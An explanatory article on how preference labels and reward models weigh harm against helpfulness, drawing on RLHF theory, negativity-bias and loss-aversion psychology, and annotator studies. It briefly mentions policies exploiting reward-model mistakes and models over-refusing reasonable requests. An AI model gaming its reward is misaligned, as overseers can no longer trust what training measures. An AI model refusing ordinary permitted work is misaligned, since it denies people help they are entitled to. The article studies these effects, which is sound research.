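# How harmful outputs are weighted against helpful ones in preference data and reward models

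## How a choice between two responses becomes a reward

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn much of their behaviour as assistants from human comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these judgments, use them to train a second model to score responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

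Raters often consider both how helpful a response is and how harmful it is. A helpful response does what the user asked, while a harmful one might give dangerous instructions, insult someone or mislead a patient. When the more helpful of two responses is also the more harmful, the rater has to weigh help against harm. How raters weigh them affects how readily the finished model complies, hedges or refuses. Psychologists have reported that people tend to give bad information more weight than equally strong good information, a tendency they call negativity bias. Whether this bias carries over into the scores depends first on what information a score built from comparisons can represent.

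### From comparisons to scores

The reward is derived from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the rater preferred. Raters find it easier to choose between responses than to score them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, observes that someone who cannot tell a response worth 7.3 from one worth 8.1 may still confidently pick the safer of two answers.

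A reward model turns such pairs into numbers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and a response. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

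When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The loss on a preference pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training lowers the average loss, so it changes the rewards most on pairs that the reward model currently ranks in the wrong order.

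Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 70 prefer B. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probability that B is preferred equals 0.7, and the formula gives 0.7 when B's score exceeds A's by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved more generally that training on this loss recovers the share of raters who prefer each response, provided that some set of scores can reproduce those shares. No set of scores can do so when, for instance, most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training then finds the closest fit possible with one score per response.

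The last step uses the reward to change the language model itself, which the RLHF literature calls the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model and maximise

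average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the price of drifting. As Zhao derives, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 1, the 70-to-30 vote above multiplies the odds of B against A by 2.3. With β at 0.1 it multiplies them by about 4,800. A moderate majority among raters can thus become near-certainty in the trained model, and this happens whether the majority was objecting to danger or to bad grammar.

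OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made the sequence standard, using about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes later recipes with many more rounds of training and a large role for rewards from automatic checks of mathematics and code. Preference-based reward models are still used for everything that programs can't check, which includes most harms.

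### The harm weight

Suppose a rater values a response at h − w × c, where h is how much the response helps and c is how much harm it does. The harm weight w is the number of units of help the rater would give up to avoid one unit of harm.

Suppose response A is detailed but contains some harmful material, with helpfulness h = 8 and harm c = 3, while response B is vague but safe, with h = 3 and c = 0. A rater who gives harm a weight of w values A at 8 − 3w and B at 3, and so picks A only if w is below 5/3, or about 1.67. A vote for B shows only that w is above that threshold, so raters with weights of 2 and 50 produce the same label.

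More pairs narrow the range. If C has h = 7 and c = 1, and D has h = 4 and c = 0, the switching point is 3. Someone who votes for B in the first comparison and for C in the second must have a weight between 1.67 and 3.

This works only with conflicting pairs, in which the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. If one response has h = 8 and c = 0 and the other has h = 3 and c = 3, the difference in value is 5 + 3w. This is positive for every w from zero upwards, so raters choose the first response however much weight they give to harm. If both responses are equally harmful, the term with w in it cancels. This reasoning assumes that raters never make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in value grows, so the error rate on pairs like the first also depends slightly on w. For that pair, the predicted agreement is 99.3% at w = 0 and 99.97% at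 w = 1, and it would take hundreds of votes on the same pair to detect the difference.

The value of w also depends on the units. If harm is measured on a scale with ten times as many points, w falls to a tenth of its value, even though nobody's choices change. A weight above 1 is evidence of negativity bias only if one unit of harm and one unit of help are equally strong by some independent standard, a condition that is hard to meet and easily overlooked.

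Ordinary preference data record only the vote, so they cannot show how often help and harm conflict in real comparisons. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from clinicians who voted between medical answers from 13 language models and also rated each answer for harmlessness, from −2 to +2. Across roughly 5,200 comparisons, the clinician's chosen answer was less harmless than the rejected one in 4.0% and tied with it in 42%. Ties on harm carry no information about w. The chosen answer was less accurate in only 2.1% of votes. Answers that failed on harmlessness also tended to score worse on the other criteria.

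In this set, responses that were good in one respect were mostly good in the others, so votes from it would give only a rough estimate of the harm weight w. Some conflicts may have been missed, since the same clinician gave both the vote and the ratings and may have wanted them to match. Questions about treatment are also very different from malicious requests, where a useful answer is harmful because it is useful. A developer who wants to learn w has to seek out malicious requests.

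### What the label drops

In the example where 70 of 100 raters prefer B, the fitted gap is 0.85 if A was mildly rude. It is also 0.85 if A gave advice that could put someone in hospital and 30 raters failed to notice or didn't mind. A more severe harm widens the gap only if it leads more raters to prefer B.

The level of agreement also can't show how much an improvement matters once nearly everyone prefers it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Both improvements draw close to 100% of the votes, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns them equal importance. They add that most preference datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. A 70% preference can't be measured from a single vote, so the reward model has to estimate how contested a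 pair is from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

Losing information about severity can even reverse which response ranks higher. Suppose seven raters in ten find A better by 1 unit, while the other three see a danger in it and rate it worse by 20. Averaging their valuations puts B ahead by 5.3 units, but counting their votes puts A ahead, with a fitted reward gap of 0.85. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extends the analysis to many responses and a mixed group of raters. If the data cover all pairs evenly, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. When valuations follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, this rule gives extreme values, including those for severe harm, less weight than an average would. The paper does not call this simply a defect, since a rule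 that follows the most extreme raters has its own dangers, but it does reduce the effect of any extra weight that individual raters put on the worst outcomes.

Even a 70-to-30 split in favor of B has several possible explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal the average direction of preference but not what produces it. All the raters could be wavering, each picking B seven times in ten, or 70% could always pick B and 30% always pick A. Alternatively, 40% could firmly prefer B while the other 60% have no preference and choose at random. The difference matters when raters disagree about a danger, because a stable 30% who see it should be treated differently from raters who are guessing. Asking the same people twice separates wavering from lasting disagreement, and letting them abstain reveals ties. The proofs are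 sound within their model, but the only supporting experiments use synthetic data. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a similar problem for a single rater, whose clear and torn judgments leave identical records. Raters would be expected to feel torn over a conflicting pair close to the point where their own choice switches.

Richer labels recover some of the information that a binary choice leaves out. Some datasets ask raters whether a response is slightly, moderately or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways of using such grades: require a larger score gap for a stronger preference, multiply the training loss by up to 3, or replace the label with a probability such as 0.95 or 0.65. Developers choose those numbers by hand. The paper's proposed alternative learns from the data how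 large a score gap corresponds to each grade, and it predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. But a grade still covers the whole difference between two responses, so "significantly better" may mean far more useful or far less dangerous.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay to swap one response for the other, for over 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The payments were hypothetical, and an advantage was expected because only the first model had payment amounts in its training data, but the result does show that the amounts carry a signal beyond the choices. However, *When Less Is More* (2025) reports that reducing graded comparisons to binary ones can improve the estimate of the true ranking. That improvement would not extend to a harm weight, which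 depends on the strength of preferences rather than their order.

### No zero point for harm

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change the differences between their rewards, so the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same. Zhao states this as a proposition and concludes that the zero level of a reward is arbitrary for each prompt. The constant also cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so the optimal policy does not change.

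A reward of −2 or +2 is therefore not enough to establish whether a response is harmful or safe. In practice one network scores responses to all prompts, but nothing in the loss ties the level of its scores to harm. If a rater has to choose between two dangerous answers, with no refusal on offer, training raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to the other, just as it would if the rater had preferred a good answer to a mediocre one. The chosen answer may even end up with a higher reward than a harmless answer to a different question. A developer who wants a cutoff needs a different kind of label. Researchers at Peking University, for example, used safe-or-unsafe judgments to train a cost model, a second scoring model whose zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

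### Where harm can gain or lose weight

The harm weight in a finished system need not match any rater's, because developers make choices that shift it at five places. The first is the question put to raters. "Which response is more helpful?" encourages them to give harm almost no weight, "Which is less harmful?" encourages them to give it a very large weight, and "Which is better?" leaves each rater to choose a weight. The second is the mix of data. If few pairs set helpfulness against harmlessness, the data barely constrain the weight. Pooling answers to different questions produces a blend of weights that depends on how many labels each question received. The third is the fitted reward, where a single score represents both helpfulness and harmlessness. That score is learned from votes, which lose information about severity, as described above.

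Some developers train separate scores for safety and helpfulness and then need a rule for combining them. With a weighted sum, a higher helpfulness score can make up for a lower safety score, whereas a safety threshold can rule out a response however useful it is. The training loss also affects how harm is weighted against helpfulness. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and developers can directly set a separate weight for each kind.

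## Psychology experiments on how people combine good and bad information

The people who compare responses already have some way of weighing harm against help before a developer chooses a question to ask them, a data mix or a training loss. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years studying how people combine good and bad information. In many experiments, people judge a person from a list of deeds or traits. In others, they decide whether a gamble is worth taking. In a smaller number, they choose between two described options, such as two parents seeking custody of a child. Only this last task resembles the rater's, which is to read two texts and pick one. Most of the famous evidence for negativity bias comes from experiments on judging people and valuing gambles, so applying it to preference data requires further argument.

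### Four forms of negativity bias

In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), Rozin and Royzman sorted the evidence for negativity bias into four forms. One is "potency", which means that a bad event has more force than a good one of the same size, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Another is "steeper gradients", which means that bad events grow in force faster than good ones as they come closer. In one of their studies, people rated a day containing one good and one bad event more negatively if it was tomorrow than if it was a month away. A third is "differentiation", which means that people have a richer set of concepts for bad things. They list 31 words for kinds of pain and 14 for kinds of pleasure.

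In the remaining form, negativity dominance, people judge a mixture of good and bad as worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. Those amounts already account for the greater potency of the loss, so a person who still dislikes the two together is showing negativity dominance. Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four forms. They open with the example that a cockroach ruins a delicious meal by briefly touching it, while no food can make a plate of cockroaches edible through contact.

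In the formula h − w × c, help minus weighted harm, potency means a large w, while dominance requires an extra deduction, d, for responses that both help and harm, making them worth h − w × c − d. Choosing again between the detailed answer (h = 8, c = 3) and the vague but safe one (h = 3, c = 0), a rater picks the detailed answer only if 3w + d is below 5. A rater with w = 1 and d = 3 therefore rejects it, as does a rater with w = 2 and no d. Comparing two mixed responses can separate these raters, because d applies to both responses and cancels. Against an answer with h = 4 and c = 1, the detailed answer wins whenever w is below 2.

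Tests for dominance also avoid some of the trouble with units, because researchers don't have to decide beforehand how much harm equals how much help. They ask people to rate the good part and the bad part separately, then the combination, and compare the combination's rating with the sum of the other two. The test does assume that one point means the same everywhere on the rating scale.

Rozin and Royzman's evidence for dominance is rather weak. In unpublished data, people rated combinations, such as a sweater worn first by someone they disliked and then by someone they liked, lower than the sum of their ratings for the parts. In a survey of a few hundred psychology students, the median answer was that a murderer would have to save 25 lives, risking his or her own each time, to be forgiven for one murder. Rozin and Royzman also asked 14 students whether they would press a button that gave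 one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and the lowest number of minutes of pleasure that changed anyone's mind was 800. But the murder and button questions also involve justice and consent, which could produce the same answers without any general bias. When asked about both losing and gaining $100, most people valued the combination at zero, the obvious answer.

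The review cites better evidence on when dominance appears. Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis (2000) found no negativity bias when people compared someone with only good attributes to someone with only bad ones. Kanouse and Hanson (1972) had argued that people give bad parts too much weight only when those parts are inseparable from the good, as with a rancid taste in a soup. A dangerous paragraph in a response is inseparable in this sense, because the rater has to accept or reject the whole response.

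In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) argue more broadly that bad events have larger, more consistent or longer-lasting effects than good events of the same kind across almost all of psychology. In one diary study they cite, bad events affected both people's good and bad moods, while good events affected only their good moods. In another, people tended to have lower well-being the day after a bad day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. They also describe a study that compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents. About a year later, the winners were no happier than a comparison group, while the accident victims were less happy. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that a lottery win and a paralysing accident are equally large events, and they put more trust in the diary studies. They also accept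 that many good events can outweigh one bad one.

The review wasn't based on a systematic search. It started from roughly 100 replies to a request for examples sent to a mailing list of social psychologists, and it put breadth ahead of the strength of the evidence in any one area. People are more likely to remember and send in striking asymmetries than null results. The review is therefore good evidence that the pattern appears in many places, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is on average. In *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, an interview on the British Psychological Society's website, one of the review's authors says that they searched hard for genuine exceptions and that none has appeared since. Rozin and Royzman are less sweeping. They think the evidence on memory favours good events over longer periods, and they report cases in which good information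 dominates bad.

### Judging a person from several deeds

*Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972) tested the theory that people judge two bad deeds together by judging each one separately and then averaging the two judgments. Students answered questions like how immoral it is both to pocket a tip left for a waitress and to poison a neighbour's barking dog. First, 81 students rated 16 bad deeds one at a time, on a scale where lower numbers meant worse. Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 8.79, pocketing the tip 4.85 and poisoning the dog 1.95. Another 100 students then rated 25 pairs of deeds, and 38 more rated 64 pairs twice each.

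Averaging predicted the ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, but its errors followed a pattern. Under averaging, replacing one deed in a pair with a milder one should improve the rating by the same amount whatever the other deed is. In the first experiment, the improvement was larger when the other deed was mild than when it was serious, and 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern individually. Birnbaum worried that students were running out of room at the bottom of the scale. He removed the worst deeds from the analysis, and in the second experiment he relabelled the scale to leave more room there, but the pattern remained. Adding a term for the distance between the two deeds cut the squared error by more than half.

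One explanation he offers is that people judge serious misdeeds more precisely than mild ones. After he rescaled the ratings with a standard statistical method, poisoning the dog had a value of 0 with a spread of 1.00, and keeping the dime had a value of 5.50 with a spread of 1.81. If each deed is weighted in inverse proportion to its spread, poisoning the dog gets 64% of the weight, and the average drops from 2.75 to 1.96. On this account, people rely more on the worse deed because they are surer how to judge it, which would explain the effect without a special aversion to bad information.

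All the deeds in Birnbaum's experiment were bad, so it can't show how people weigh bad against good. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) summarise related work that mixed the two. People still judged someone who had committed one very bad deed to be immoral, even after several very moral ones. Similarly, they rated someone with one favourable and one unfavourable trait as only slightly more likeable than someone with two unfavourable traits, whereas averaging would put the mixed person halfway between someone with two unfavourable traits and someone with two favourable ones.

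The size of the effect also depends on who is judging. In *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, Forsyth (1985) asked people to judge someone who kept or broke a moral norm, with good or bad results. When the result was extremely bad, judges who scored high on idealism, roughly the belief that the right action need not harm anyone, gave less weight to the person having kept the norm. Two raters could therefore notice the same harm in a conflicting pair and still disagree because their moral outlooks differ.

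In all these experiments, though, participants are judging a person, whose past can change what a deed means. *Moral contamination* (2022) found that an actor's ethical history affects how people perceive good deeds but not bad ones. A rater usually doesn't know which model wrote a response, so no history makes a good response look suspect. The rater may still form an impression of the author from the response itself, and such impressions are central to the leading explanation of why bad deeds weigh so much.

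### Why harm and helpfulness may count in opposite ways

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed in 1989 that people give most weight to the behaviour that is most diagnostic, meaning that it best distinguishes one kind of person from another. A feature is highly diagnostic of a category if most members have it and few non-members do, like the placenta in mammals.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a negativity bias. Suppose 20% of dishonest people would steal from a colleague in a given year, but only 1% of honest people would. Seeing the theft multiplies the odds that the person is dishonest by 20. Suppose also that 90% of honest people would return a lost wallet, compared with 60% of dishonest people. Seeing the wallet returned multiplies the odds that the person is honest by only 1.5. An observer who updates correctly will give the theft far more weight,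 because honest people rarely steal but dishonest people often behave well.

The asymmetry reverses for judgments of ability, because able people sometimes make foolish mistakes but people without the ability can rarely produce a brilliant solution. Rozin and Royzman report that Skowronski and Carlston tested this in 1992 and found that dishonest acts outweighed honest ones, while intelligent acts outweighed stupid ones. Someone who behaved very intelligently once and stupidly three times still seemed intelligent. This is a problem for the claim that bad is stronger than good almost everywhere, unless "all else equal" also means that the good and bad information are equally diagnostic.

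If raters treat harm as a matter of morality and helpfulness as a matter of ability, they should judge harm mainly by a response's worst passage and helpfulness mainly by its best. One harmful passage would count heavily against a response even if the rest were harmless, and one excellent explanation would count heavily in its favour even if a few sentences were clumsy. This doesn't predict which response a rater will prefer when the more helpful one is also more harmful, because a brilliant and dangerous answer provides highly diagnostic evidence both for and against it. It also isn't always clear whether a rater will take an error as evidence about ability or morality. A wrong drug dose could be seen as a forgivable slip or as an unforgivable harm.

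There are two reasons to doubt that diagnosticity explains everything. First, Rozin and Royzman point out that heroic acts are surely as rare and as diagnostic as murders, yet most people don't think one rescue cancels a murder. Second, diagnosticity describes how people infer a lasting trait from behaviour, but a rater asked to pick the better response can judge the text without considering what sort of author would write it. The account applies to preference data only if raters make that inference anyway, for example by trusting the rest of an answer less once they find something dangerous in it.

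### Losses, gains and the reference point

The best-known number for the weight of bad outcomes comes from research on gambles. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured the difference in a study of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student attended three one-hour sessions for a flat payment of $25 and made a long series of choices, most of them between a gamble and a range of certain amounts. The researchers then fitted this value function for each student:

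v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β describe how quickly extra dollars lose their effect, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. With these values, winning $100 is worth about 58 and losing $100 is worth about −129.

The raw answers show the same asymmetry without curve-fitting. To accept an even chance of losing $25, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $61. The required win was $101 for a possible loss of $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150. The asymmetry mostly disappeared when every outcome was a gain. The median student would accept a $30 drop in a bet's smaller prize, from $50 to $20, if the larger prize rose by $29, from $120 to $149. So the students gave extra weight to losses, not just to the worse of two outcomes.

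A median of 2.25 from 25 students is weak support for a general constant, and later estimates are mostly lower. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) collects several. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reviewed 17 studies of gambles and put λ at 1.31. Neumann and Böckenholt reviewed 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. A larger review by Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) found a value between these figures and 2.25.

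Some critics doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. Loss aversion implies that people should prefer an even bet to win or lose $10 over one to win or lose $20. Yechiam (2018) re-examined the early studies and disputed how well they supported such claims. David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018) went further and argued that losses do not, in general, have more impact than gains. They attribute part of the evidence to inertia. People who own a mug ask for more money to give it up than others will pay to get one, but perhaps because both groups prefer to leave things as they are. Collins reviewed these critiques in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption* and was not fully persuaded by their stronger claims.

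The replies draw on more data than the original study did. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues (2020) found loss aversion in several large samples, but its strength varied with people's age, education and knowledge of what they were choosing. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 choice problems in 19 countries and reproduced most of the original patterns, often with smaller effects. Rozin and Royzman, who support the general idea, say that simple wins and losses of money did not reliably produce loss aversion in their unpublished data. Overall, the evidence suggests a moderate effect that varies with the people, the stakes and the method, and 2.25 is probably too high for a typical value.

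Even an exact λ would not give the harm weight, because comparing two texts has no obvious reference point, and changing the reference point can reverse the rater's choice. Take the same detailed and safe answers, and suppose that λ is 2 and that a unit of harm matters as much as a unit of help. If the rater treats the safe answer as the baseline, switching to the detailed one gains 5 in help and loses 3 in safety. The loss counts double, so the switch is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and the rater stays with the safe answer. If the rater treats the detailed answer as the baseline, switching to the safe one gains 3 in safety and loses 5 in help. That switch is worth 3 − 10 = −7, so the rater stays with the detailed answer. A Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero that could serve as the reference point, and KTO, which takes its value function from prospect theory, has to supply its own.

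### Choosing and rejecting

Eldar Shafir's experiments in *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993) come closer to what raters do. In the best-known problem, people read descriptions of two parents in a custody dispute. The first parent was average in every respect. The second had striking advantages, including a very close relationship with the child, and striking drawbacks, including a lot of travel for work. When Shafir asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose the second parent. When he asked a different group which parent should be denied custody, 55% chose the same parent.

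These figures add up to 119%, but they should add up to about 100% if choosing and rejecting expressed the same preference. Shafir proposed that people give more weight to advantages when choosing, because they are looking for reasons to choose, and more weight to drawbacks when rejecting, because they are looking for reasons to reject. A single reward per response can't reproduce this pattern, because under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that A is the worse response equals the probability that B is the better one.

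Many Labs 2 (2018), a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated published experiments, included the custody problem and did not reproduce the original finding. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) tried again with about a thousand participants and also found no support for it. The wording of a question may still matter, but these results give little reason to expect a large effect from just replacing "better" with "worse". Asking which response is more harmful is a different change, because raters are then supposed to ignore helpfulness.

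### Four predictions for preference data

Potency and dominance both predict that raters will favour the safer response when the other response in the pair is more helpful. If the gaps in helpfulness and harm are equally large by some separate measure, the safer response should win more than half of the votes. A majority for safety in an unselected set of pairs would be much weaker evidence, because the harms in those pairs might be larger than the benefits.

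**Asking for the worse response may raise the weight of harm.** Suppose 55 of 100 raters pick the safer response as the better one. If Shafir was right, more than 55 of another 100 should pick the riskier response as the worse one. After the failed replications, this prediction has the least support from experiments on choice, but it is easy to test by asking one group of raters which response is better and a similar group which is worse, using the same pairs.

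Negativity bias predicts that a good answer with one harmful passage will score below the sum of the separate ratings for its good and bad parts. The same passage might even lower a good answer's score more than a mediocre one's. Rozin and Royzman cite work suggesting that people may judge an "irresponsible father" more harshly than irresponsibility in general. These predictions apply mainly to serious harms, because studies of how people form impressions find a clearer negativity bias with extreme traits than with mild ones.

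The claim that a loss trains better models if it penalizes bad outputs more is the one least connected to the experiments, which describe how people judge and not how a model should learn. Baumeister and colleagues offer an evolutionary argument for it: an animal that misses an opportunity may regret it, while one that ignores a danger even once may die. Animals can also learn to avoid a food after a single bout of nausea, although Rozin and Royzman know of no rigorous comparison with equally strong rewards. But when people repeatedly choose between symbols and learn which ones bring rewards, studies often find that they learn more from good outcomes. Germain Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) estimated separate learning rates and found that people adjusted more after outcomes that were better than expected than after worse ones. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2017) found the same for the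 option people had chosen but the reverse for the one they had turned down, which suggests that people learn most from whatever confirms their choice. In a language model, a heavier penalty on bad outputs could reduce harmful answers but increase over-refusal, so a test of whether the model is better has to count both.

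## How paid annotators rate harm

Developers buy many of their preference labels from crowdworkers and contractors, who often get only brief instructions for comparing responses. Most of the evidence on how these annotators weigh harm is indirect. It comes from their overall quality scores, the principles they seem to follow, and how often they agree with one another.

### What lowers a quality score

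In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what goes into an overall score by checking which faults accompany a low one. They considered ten kinds of fault, including harmful content, factual errors, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. They collected 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. Most came from four language models of the time, and the rest were reference answers from existing datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each fault was present. Another group, who never saw the list of faults, rated each text from 1 to 5 on whatever grounds they thought important.

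The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the faults. Each fault's weight is the number of points it is expected to take off the score. Refusal had the largest weight, and harmful content had a weight of zero. Factual errors and misreported details from the prompt also lowered the score, but by much less than refusal did.

The zero weight for harm is almost no evidence of how much the raters minded it. The crowdworkers marked 0.83% of one model's texts as harmful, 0.56% of the reference answers, and none of the texts from the other three models. If each source supplied 180 texts, only two or three texts in the whole study were marked harmful. The regression was also a lasso, which sets a fault's weight to exactly zero unless the fault explains enough of the variation in scores. In the usual version of the lasso, with the penalty of 0.01 that Hosking and colleagues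 used, a fault this rare gets a weight only if it lowers the score by about 3.6 points on a scale 4 points wide, assuming harm doesn't tend to occur together with the other faults. Refusal appeared in about 2% of the texts and had to lower the score by only about half a point. The researchers expect harm to affect scores in general and attribute its absence here to capable models and mild tasks.

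The refusal result is real but narrow. It rests on roughly 17 texts, and all of the requests were innocuous, so refusing them prevented no harm. The instructions also told raters to imagine they had sent the prompt and consider how happy they would be with the response, which gave them little reason to think about harm to anyone else. The study suggests that people strongly dislike pointless refusals, but it can't show whether they would accept a dangerous answer to avoid a refusal.

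A fault's weight also depends on how reliably people notice it. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, annotators scored 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factual errors. Unreliable markings make a regression underestimate a fault's effect, so factual errors may matter more to raters than their low weight implies. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively and compared the crowdworkers' markings with their own more careful ones. They found factual errors in 12.5% of the cautious responses, while the crowdworkers found them in 7.1%. For the assertive responses, the figures were 24.6% and 2.2%. If annotators seem to give little weight to harms such as false medical advice, they may be missing the errors that make the advice dangerous.

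Dislike of a response on one criterion can also lower its ratings on others. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed annotators a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators marked it as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in it, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts without regard to the prompt. Ratings of help and harm may therefore not be independent even when annotators give them separately, which would undermine a test for negativity dominance.

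The annotators who looked for listed faults also gave overall scores, and those scores were more closely related to almost every fault than the scores from annotators who had never seen the list. Asking annotators to fill in a harm checklist before they choose a response would probably raise the weight they give to harm in the same way, even if the final question stayed the same.

### When principles conflict

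In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) estimated annotators' priorities from labels that developers had already collected. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up a chatbot's rules with public input. For each preference pair, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which response followed each principle better, or whether neither did. In about 15 to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses. The researchers counted how often the annotator's choice agreed with one principle over another, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to give each principle a priority score, comparing principles instead of responses.

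In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, the annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom. This order is hardly surprising in data that Anthropic collected to make models less harmful, and it can't be read as the priority that the same people would give to harm if asked which response was better overall. (In Peking University's data, which has both kinds of label, the overall label was slightly closer to helpfulness than to safety, by a margin within the statistical error.)

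No principle won all of its conflicts. Annotators may be weighing principles against each other instead of treating any of them as a fixed ban, but an occasional win for helpfulness over a safety principle is weak evidence of this, because there is a lot of unexplained disagreement even in easy cases. When every principle that applied favored the same response, the annotators in Anthropic's data still chose the other one 28.9% of the time. Some of these disagreements must come from mistakes by annotators and others from mistakes by GPT-4o, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a response is cruel also takes discretion.

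Buyl and colleagues used the same method to check how closely reward models follow the annotators. They ranked the principles by priority for the annotators and for each reward model, then calculated the share of principle pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings would give 0%, and unrelated ones about 50%. Two reward models they trained on Anthropic's labels scored 14.3% and 20.5%. The most downloaded reward model for this dataset, which was also trained on other data, scored 28.4%. Each figure has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The reward models therefore mostly kept the annotators' order, with some large exceptions. For example, respect for non-Western views had a much lower priority in one model than it did for the annotators. A reward model could also match the annotators' order exactly and still weight harm much more or less heavily than they do.

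The language models trained on these rewards seemed to follow the annotators much less closely. A version of Llama-3 8B reversed 71.2% of the principle pairs and a version of Mistral-7B reversed 43.9%, which Buyl and colleagues take as a sign that RLHF may fail to pass on annotators' priorities. This evidence is weak because the same two models reversed 69.0% and 39.1% before RLHF, so most of the gap already existed. The test also measured how the models chose between two written responses, which is a different skill from writing a safe one. The Llama model went against unanimous principles about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that it had trouble with the question itself.

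### Inconsistent raters and lenient ones

Averaging enough harm ratings would cancel out annotators' mistakes if those mistakes were random. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found reason to doubt that they are, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

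The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across individuals, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. A developer who filters out unreliable annotators could therefore unintentionally adopt a stricter definition of harm.

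Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias towards leniency among annotators without firm views. The rating scale may explain part of it. Someone who rates nearly every request at 95 has little room to contradict themselves, and someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent but gives the developer no useful information. Filtering for consistency might remove careless annotators, but it might also remove those who try to draw distinctions and sometimes fail. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also found that annotators' demographics, political views and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

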